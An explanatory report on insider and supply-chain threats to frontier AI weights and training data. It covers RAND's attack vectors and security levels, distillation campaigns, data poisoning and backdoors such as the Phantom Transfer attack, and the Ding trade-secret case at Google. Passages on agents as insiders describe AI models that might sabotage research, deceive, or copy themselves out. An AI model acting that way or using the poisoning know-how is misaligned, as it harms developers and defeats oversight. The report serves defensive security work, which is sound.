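# Insider and Pipeline Threats to AI Model Weights and Training Data

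## How a frontier model is built and who can interfere

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its time. Its core is a large file of numbers, called the model weights, which a developer produces by training the model on text, code, images and other data. Whoever holds that file can run and alter the model. The model's pipeline is everything that turns raw data into a working product, and an insider is any person or AI agent whose authorised access to the pipeline could let them do harm. The two main harms are stealing the model and changing what the pipeline produces.

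Weights are worth stealing because they cost a great deal to make and very little to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the development cost of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND, a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief with the file needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run it. RAND also defined five security levels for weights, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states.

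### From web data to a working product

Suppose a company is building a language model to sell as a coding assistant. Its engineers first assemble a data set by downloading web pages and public code, buying more data from commercial aggregators, and filtering out duplicates and junk. The company's data engineers can edit the result directly, but strangers wrote most of it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that an outsider can therefore plant harmful material without entering the company. It cites a security researcher with the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules. An attacker of this kind can't be sure that the planted text will survive the filters or have any effect.

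Pretraining comes next. A program feeds the model text, has it predict each next token, measures the error (the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The run repeats this over trillions of tokens and periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights. The other assets at this stage are the training code and the job configuration, a file that sets which data the run loads, how much each step changes the weights and where the run saves its output. The engineers who launch runs can usually change both. Infrastructure staff and the cloud provider's administrators control the machines the run uses, and outside programmers maintain many of the software libraries it depends on.

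A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning applies the same training method to a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as programming questions with good answers. Staff, contractors or other AI models write these examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a person or another model.

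Fewer people can reach the example sets, practice tasks and graders than can reach the open web. Banerjee and Aarne note that most of this later data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access, although "thumbs up" ratings from a public product may feed into training. They suspect that developers vet the private data less strictly than the web data. AI systems help produce some of it, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue employee or a rogue model could corrupt synthetic training data, reinforcement learning tasks or the AI graders.

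Before release, a team runs the model through an evaluation harness, the software that sets test tasks, carries out the model's actions and scores the results. The assets at this stage are the test questions, logs and scores, which the evaluation team and any outside testers can access. Managers use the scores to decide whether to release the model, so a false score can lead them to release a defective model even if nobody has tampered with the model itself. Evaluation is also risky because the model acts inside the harness, sometimes with tools and a network connection.

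The finished weights go into storage beside the earlier checkpoints, and copies tend to multiply. RAND's description of SL2 allows for untracked copies inside a company's network, because researchers may move weights to another server for an experiment. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on SL5, said in the talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops that year. Few researchers need to read the file itself. To study or fine-tune the model, they need to send inputs through it and get results back, and RAND argues that a restricted software interface can provide this without exposing the weights.

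Serving means loading the weights onto machines that answer customers' requests. Most customers connect through an application programming interface (API), which accepts text and returns text. Production engineers control the serving code and the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes each user's text. Other customers use "on-premises" deployments, where a separate organisation runs the model independently, and RAND includes these among the places that need protection. That organisation's staff may then be able to reach the weights too.

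### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security classifies harms by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain protected information, and an employee who copies a checkpoint to a private drive breaches it. Integrity means that data and systems stay free of unauthorised changes. Someone who slips altered examples into a data set breaches integrity even if they take no files. Availability means that systems work when people need them, and a saboteur who stalls a training run attacks it.

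Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had less attention than confidentiality or availability. Companies have a commercial reason to protect availability because outages cost them revenue. RAND's study addresses the confidentiality of weights, not integrity or availability. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity, and they propose dividing attacks on it into two kinds. *Sabotage* makes a model worse at its work. *Subversion* makes the model advance the attacker's interests, through either a steady political slant or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present.

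One attack can fall into more than one of these categories. In RAND's example, an attacker might make a model less accurate at screening network traffic for malicious content as one step in a plan to steal the weights.

### Five kinds of insider

An insider already has access that an outside attacker must first obtain. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden model behaviour, observes that legitimate access makes it easier both to poison training data and to steal weights. Insiders vary considerably in what they know or intend.

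The **deliberate thief or saboteur** may be motivated by money, conviction or a grievance, or may work for a foreign intelligence service. RAND notes that a recruiter can hide who is behind a request and invent a cause that suits the employee's beliefs, so even a willing accomplice may not know whom the act serves. An insider's opportunities also depend on rank. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, while junior researchers handle data and weights every day with less visibility.

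The **careless employee** means no harm but may expose a password or misconfigure a storage system. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to such people.

An **employee whose account an outsider has taken over** may have made no mistake. The outsider appears in the company's logs as a known user with valid credentials, so rules that stop only strangers will not work. RAND argues for insider controls on the grounds that limiting what genuine employees can do reduces both the risk from insiders and the risk from stolen accounts.

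**Contractors and suppliers** have access but are managed by another organisation. They include data-labelling firms, cloud operators, code-hosting services and security vendors, some of which have suppliers of their own. According to RAND, intruders entered the identity-management company Okta through one of its vendors in 2022 and from there gained access to 366 companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a third-party contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

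The newest kind of insider is an **AI agent with credentials**, a model that acts through software tools and has permission to, say, edit code or start training jobs. Apollo Research's June 2026 memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, treats insider risk as authorised access combined with a damaging action, whether or not anyone intended the damage. An agent with access can do damage through a plain error or by pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend. Most of the US government frameworks that Apollo Research reviewed refer to "a person", so they may not cover agents. The memorandum's examples of sabotage and deception come mainly from research tests, and Apollo Research accepts that behaviour under adversarial testing may not recur in ordinary use. The case for treating agents as insiders does not depend on those tests, because an agent with access could do damage by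 mistake, as a careless employee could.

### Weight theft and distillation

A competitor can also profit from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, records the answers, and trains a second model on them to respond similarly. AI companies routinely do this to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains. The practice is disputed when a developer distills a rival's model against the rival's terms of use. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

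In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names those companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy and cites the scale of the campaigns as an indication. The scale is good evidence that the campaigns were deliberate, but weaker evidence that distillation is so central to the companies' development, because the number of requests does not show how much of a finished model's ability came from the answers.

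Distillation does not require a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same month, reports that the operators manipulated exchanges with the model to extract its protected reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from the final answer, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Defenders therefore monitor how accounts use the model. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that send thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence, as of October 2026, that newer defensive methods were cutting the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent.

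Someone who steals a model's weights gets the exact model without repeating the training, and can run it out of the developer's sight. They can then remove its safety behaviour with further training. Someone who distils the model instead has to supply and train a second model, and gets an imitation that has mainly the abilities their prompts drew out. RAND still lists distillation among the routes to a model's weights "or a functional equivalent". It also lists model extraction, an attempt to calculate the weights themselves from the model's answers. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible extraction is, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

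### How theft differs from tampering

One trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. A thief has to move them out of the developer's systems, and RAND considers their size an advantage for the defender, who can monitor or block large transfers more easily than small ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model. The lack of documented thefts offers limited reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

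Only the weights are large enough for their size to hinder theft. The methods behind a model may fit into a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart notes, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, according to a separate RAND report on these "algorithmic insights."

An attacker who wants to tamper with a model has to get something into it, but that something may be tiny. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights, so monitoring for large transfers would not catch this kind of attack. Reviewers also can't read the change by comparing two versions, as they can with ordinary software, because training spreads the effect of a poisoned example across a vast number of weights, as it does with every other example. The model may also pass its tests if the bad behaviour appears only in response to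 a trigger. Screening the data before training can fail too. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even with a full explanation of how the attack worked.

Cruder tampering leaves detectable traces. Setting weights to zero produces an obvious pattern, and adding random noise raises the loss above the values logged with earlier checkpoints. If someone swaps the whole file, a checksum (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) will expose the swap, provided that the developer recorded the correct value beforehand. But a checksum cannot detect poisoned weights that the approved training run itself produced, because the file has not changed since the run.

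Banerjee and Aarne think simple degradation is relatively easy to detect because benchmark scores fall, but Thiergart worries that covert sabotage with a gradual effect could set a developer back substantially before anyone noticed. Detection probably depends on the size of the damage. A collapse in performance is obvious, but a small shortfall looks much like an ordinary disappointing training run, because nobody knows exactly how good a new model should have been.

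Tampering can also be easier to repair than theft. A developer cannot recall a stolen file, but it can recover from tampering by retraining from a clean checkpoint, if it kept one and can work out when the change was made.

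## RAND's catalogue of ways to steal model weights

Defences against weight theft have to work the first time. Much of the public discussion of them uses the vocabulary of a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. The report sets out who might try to steal a model, how they could do it and what it would take to stop them.

The team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security specialists, security experts from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, government guidance and accounts of past breaches. From this material they compiled a list of "attack vectors", the possible routes to a model's weights. They normally listed a vector only if they found evidence that someone had used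 it against a real system. They made exceptions for new vectors that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work, and for vectors that several experts had seen used in cases that never became public.

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using existing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth is specific to AI and includes flaws in machine-learning software, distillation and extraction. The other four are access to networks that are hard to reach, physical entry to buildings and machines, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence, which ranges from bribery to training a spy to apply for a job. RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example,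 a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to someone who gets into the server room.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by the resources behind a single operation. It labels the classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity".

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
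| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

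Insiders are an odd fit in OC3, since a disgruntled researcher has access but far less than a million dollars to spend. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, although the safeguards only partly overlap.

### How far to trust the feasibility scores

For every route and every class of attacker, RAND gives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that one operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are some of the scores:

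| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising outside code that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy among job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining digital access to an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
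| Calculating the weights from the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In these scores, "success" means only that a step brings the attacker closer to the weights, and the assumed victim is an average technology company with basic protection. A 5 for tricking staff therefore does not mean that a criminal gang has an 80 per cent chance of stealing a frontier model. But each score covers a single operation, and attackers can try again. If an attack has a 30 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

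The scores are also expert judgements, not measurements. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops. It discarded any view that documented cases contradicted, then settled on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of the remaining opinions. The case histories are good evidence that most of these methods have worked somewhere, but they cannot establish how often a given attacker would succeed against a given company. A difference of one point between two routes may therefore mean little.

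The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical entry, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. Most agreed that nobody really knew about the AI-specific routes. They also agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND thinks the scores may be too low overall, partly because the most skilled operations tend to stay secret.

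The scores are most useful for identifying threats that only states pose. Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for at least one class of state operation, although RAND counts eight in its text. These routes include armed break-ins and spies among job candidates. A company could reasonably ignore them only if it is planning for criminals and not for foreign intelligence services.

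### The five security levels

Each security level is a set of safeguards against the attacker class with the same number, and includes all the safeguards of the levels below it. RAND intends the levels for comparing a company's precautions with the protection they are likely to give, and says they are not a compliance standard.

**SL1** should stop amateurs. The company lets only certain groups of employees access the weights, logs which accounts do so, and requires multi-factor authentication. Ordinary cloud services provide much of what these controls need.

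**SL2** should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. A company at SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops, gives staff hardware security keys, and has an outside firm test its defences. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, and warns that they are among the biggest risks at this level.

**SL3** addresses crime syndicates and insiders. Authorised staff work with the weights through restricted software and can no longer read them directly. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company also maintains two independent layers of defence, so that either should hold even if the other fails completely.

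**SL4** is meant to defend against the standard operations of leading state agencies, and its protections no longer rely on software alone. Hardware limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The company also uses confidential computing, which keeps data in a protected area of the chip while the chip is working on it. The company needs a security team of about 100 people and four independent layers of defence.

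**SL5** is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states make a top priority. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave it in a month. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and there are eight independent layers of security. Even with these measures, RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations.

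### One employee at three levels

Suppose a researcher studies how a company's model works and has permission to read its weights.

At SL2, the researcher connects to the internal network, confirms their identity with a hardware key and opens the file. They may copy the weights to another company server for an experiment, but not to a laptop. The system records every access in a log that nobody can edit. If the researcher decides to steal the weights, the log will help investigators afterwards, but it won't stop the researcher from reading the file.

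At SL3, RAND rules out direct read access to the weights even for authorised staff, because anyone who can read the file can easily copy it. Researchers can instead send inputs to the model through functions that the security team has checked. If their work needs custom code, they can upload it to a server that returns only a limited amount of data. RAND would limit this kind of access to 100 people, and suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model. If a usable copy took up only a tenth of the space, as RAND advises companies to assume, extracting it would take about eight years.

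For research that needs unlimited output, RAND suggests using an isolated computer or network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. At most 50 people would have access, and only 20 could copy the weights. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. The company would also screen everyone with access every six months.

At SL4, the researcher's requests pass through a specialised device that cannot run arbitrary code. It accepts questions for the model and, if necessary, instructions for training or fine-tuning, so the researcher can no longer upload custom code from outside the protected area. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, giving colleagues time to notice and block a malicious one. Phones and laptops are not allowed near the machines, and even two employees together cannot reach the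 machines without further approval. RAND recommends a vetting programme modelled on the US government's programme for people who work with nuclear weapons.

This would make the researcher's work much less convenient. Popular software for debugging models and studying their internals does not meet even the SL3 rules, because it reads all the weights. A company that adopted SL3 would have to replace those tools or move the work into the isolated room.

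### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A company that protected its weights perfectly could still lose the methods it used to make them. In July 2026, RAND published a companion study on these methods, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves an AI system, such as a better model architecture, a way to clean training data or a cheaper way to run a finished model.

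Such insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power that a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power required to reach a fixed level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months. A thief who takes a weights file gets one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later builds. But using the method requires computers, data and engineers. A small criminal group might be able to run a stolen model but have no use for a stolen training method except to sell it.

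Model weights can be kept in a few places behind a controlled interface, but an insight may be spread across source code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it, and many of those people need it to do their jobs. Participants in the study's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

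The study lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from the weights report, but six are specific to insights, including risks from former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of staff in conversation. The evidence is again expert judgement, this time from a panel of 20. The panel considered human intelligence gathering the most serious threat. It also rated several routes, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems, as feasible for every class of attacker, down to amateurs. An AI system can also cause a leak. For example, a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase might show a secret technique to an employee who has no permission to see it.

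Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which address the same five classes of attacker and add to the protections for weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good ordinary practice. At ISL3, the company classifies its information by sensitivity, divides its network into separate parts and runs an insider-threat programme. ISL4 and ISL5 may require shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The central principle is compartmentalisation, under which each person learns only what their work requires. This hampers a research organisation, because staff can no longer discuss their problems freely with colleagues. A company may therefore choose different levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

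### Where leading developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at broadly SL3, which would be enough to stop criminals and insiders but not states. This single rating cannot show how the companies differ. As examples of lapses, the essay cites the Mythos Preview incident and a hacker who reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. Neither account describes a theft of weights. The OpenAI case is closer to a theft of insights, which a company may guard much less well than its files.

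Thiergart's remark in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops is hard to reconcile with SL3. SL2 already forbids this, and the levels are cumulative, so a company that allowed it would not have reached even SL2, whatever other protections it had. Perhaps the laptops were exceptions, or the companies have since removed the files. Even so, a company rated "broadly SL3" could still have a gap that an insider would be well placed to find.

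Sources agree more firmly that nobody has reached SL5. RAND called it impossible in 2024. More recently, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reported that developers' current best practices fall short of it. The paper predicts that, on the present course, AI systems will automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. The task force, which Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner, has worked with security engineers from the leading companies, so it has better information than most outsiders. But it exists to promote work on SL5, which gives it a reason to stress how far developers fall short.

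### Work towards SL5

In March 2026, the task force published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The goal is for a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, not to operate at that level immediately. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

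Under the draft, a company develops, trains and internally uses its models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and digitally signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if every other safeguard fails. Staff need the highest of five clearance levels to enter sensitive areas without an escort, and must go in pairs.

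Some of the necessary equipment does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement is evidence of the companies' interest, but not of a commitment to the plan.

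Unlike the 2024 report, the draft seeks to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Its insider threats also include AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. This version has no safeguards specifically against such models, although many of the defences against states would also apply.

### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

RAND's experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would be enough against any attacker. Others claimed that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND took a position between these, judging that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, but that companies could develop the missing safeguards, probably with help from national security agencies.

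The summary of the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* says that Iran's secret nuclear programme and most US government agencies failed to prevent breaches. It attributes such failures to the complexity of computer systems. A system has millions of components, most of which its owners have never heard of, and many of them can undermine its security. Even isolated networks are vulnerable. RAND's table gives a top-priority state operation a score of 4 for gaining digital access to one, which means a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success.

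But to steal the weights, someone who gets into an isolated network still has to move a very large file past a physical limit on outgoing data and any other remaining layers. SL5 could therefore prevent a theft without keeping every intruder out. This is a good reply for weights, but a much weaker one for insights and sabotage, since neither requires an attacker to move a large file.

Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they have not solved. Private companies may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. Nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned material in outside data, so the draft requires companies to isolate such data until software and human reviewers have checked it. It is also unclear whether encrypted connections between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state.

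Whether the connections are safe could greatly affect research speed. If they are not, large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical storage, and training one model across several distant sites may become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative in which sites exchange training updates once a day by carrying storage devices between them. RAND's experts also disagreed about how much security measures would disrupt everyday work. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some believed output limits would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to harm it severely.

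Competition makes these costs harder to accept. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 suited the models of its time and that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure it to rush. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes sharing the burden through a national effort to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues argue that once AI systems do most AI research, a company will get more value from using a model internally, which it can do on an isolated network, than from serving customers. Serving customers at SL5 would still require specialised secure hardware, and RAND knew of no working example in 2024.

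Preparing now and switching later postpones most of the disruption to research, but it depends on the company recognising when to switch. Six months is a long time when models are improving quickly, and switching would not protect weights that a state had already copied.

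## Employees and partners who copied what they were allowed to see

In the best-documented theft from a frontier AI developer, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential documents that his job entitled him to read and uploaded them to his own account. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. A judge upheld the trade secret convictions but threw out the espionage ones. As of October 2026, both Ding and the US government were appealing.

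Ding took designs for computing systems, not model weights. His case is still a useful test of how well a leading developer can spot theft by its own staff, because prosecutors described Google's controls in detail and dated nearly every step. Model weights have leaked from Meta and the French company Mistral, apparently through people who had permission to hold them.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that many developers use to train models. The work gave him authorised access to confidential information about Google's machines, the software that managed them and the models that ran on them.

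The charges cover seven categories of trade secret. Several concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google designs for AI work: its internal specifications, the machines built around it and the software that controls it. Others concern Google's GPU machines and a custom network card that moves data quickly between computers. Together, the documents described how Google joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer that can train and run large models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on the chip maker Nvidia.

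Like the algorithmic insights in RAND's companion study, these designs are of little use on their own. A thief would also have to obtain the chips, build the machines and write much of the software.

Ding made the first upload on 21 May 2022. Within a month, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, had offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

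Published totals for the theft differ because they count different things. The indictment gives more than 1,000 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports a government total of 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, a figure that probably covers only the documents that contained trade secrets.

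### Which controls missed the theft

Google used guards and badge readers to control entry to its buildings, and staff needed a recognised device and two-factor authentication to use its network. A data loss prevention system, which checks for protected information leaving a network, monitored and logged certain transfers. Google also logged uploads to file-sharing services and limited network access for employees who travelled to China. Automated tools and human analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as a login far from where the same employee had just used a badge. Only staff whose jobs required access could open the documents that Ding took.

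Prosecutors had a reason to describe these measures generously, because US law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even by their account, nothing alerted Google during almost a year of uploads, although investigators later found traces of them in the company's records. Many of the measures are designed to stop outsiders, and Ding had a genuine account, an approved device and a legitimate need to read the files.

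The US Department of Justice gives these dates for the end of the affair:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | Ding makes the last of the first series of uploads |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | While in China, he uploads more files to a second personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | Google has detected the new upload. Ding speaks to an investigator and signs a statement that he has deleted all copies |
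| 14 December 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, suspends his access, searches his past activity and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home and seizes his devices |

Google's monitoring worked once, on 2 December, but the company's response relied on Ding's honesty. He told the investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He did not mention the files already stored in his first account. The US Department of Justice says that he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he must have done it after signing the statement.

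Google discovered the main theft only after it learned of the engineer's Beijing presentation and searched his history. This was nineteen months after the first upload in that series and almost eight months after the last. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the exfiltration, which is fair for the December files but misleading for the files that led to the charges.

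The same search on 8 December would probably have revealed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. Google might then have prevented the download to Ding's computer, although the files had already been in his personal account for months. When an employee sends confidential files to a private account, investigators should use their existing tools to check for earlier transfers before they accept an explanation.

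### From fourteen convictions to seven

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). In February 2025 they increased the charges to fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of document.

The two offences differ mainly in who is supposed to benefit. To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that the defendant knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent connected with one. A private company in China does not count as such a body or agent merely because it is Chinese.

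Ding's lawyers disputed both charges. They argued at the start of the trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that being a bad employee was not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In closing, they said that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports. The jury convicted him on every count on 29 January 2026.

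The judge, Vince Chhabria, was troubled by the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023. Their evidence that Ding meant to work with Chinese state bodies came mostly from the following autumn and winter. By then he was citing national AI policy to investors and applying to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power.

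Courthouse News reports that at a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. The government replied that Ding could have had the plan from the beginning, and that the December 2023 download was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria answered that the theft was already complete in April, and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the download as a separate theft.

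On 29 June the judge refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial but postponed deciding whether he had intended to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August the judge found insufficient evidence of such intent or knowledge, but enough evidence to support the seven theft convictions, Reuters reports. The espionage case therefore failed for lack of proof, but Ding may still have planned to work with the Chinese state, as his later presentations suggest.

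Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", a finding that helped Ding in court. Even so, Ding, working alone, took more than 1,000 confidential files from Google and went undetected for over a year. An insider with professional help from an intelligence service would presumably be harder to catch.

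### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each count. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports the same prison term but a fine of $25,000.

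The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to a 2026 Associated Press story that ABC News carried, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*. It faces a demanding standard, because it must persuade the appeal court that a reasonable jury could have found the intent that Chhabria thought unproven. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The number of convictions could therefore rise again or fall to zero.

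On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Ding's business partners, namely Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus had accepted Zhisuan into its start-up programme and invested in it in return for a share of the business (seven per cent, according to the indictment). The sanctions forbid Americans to invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

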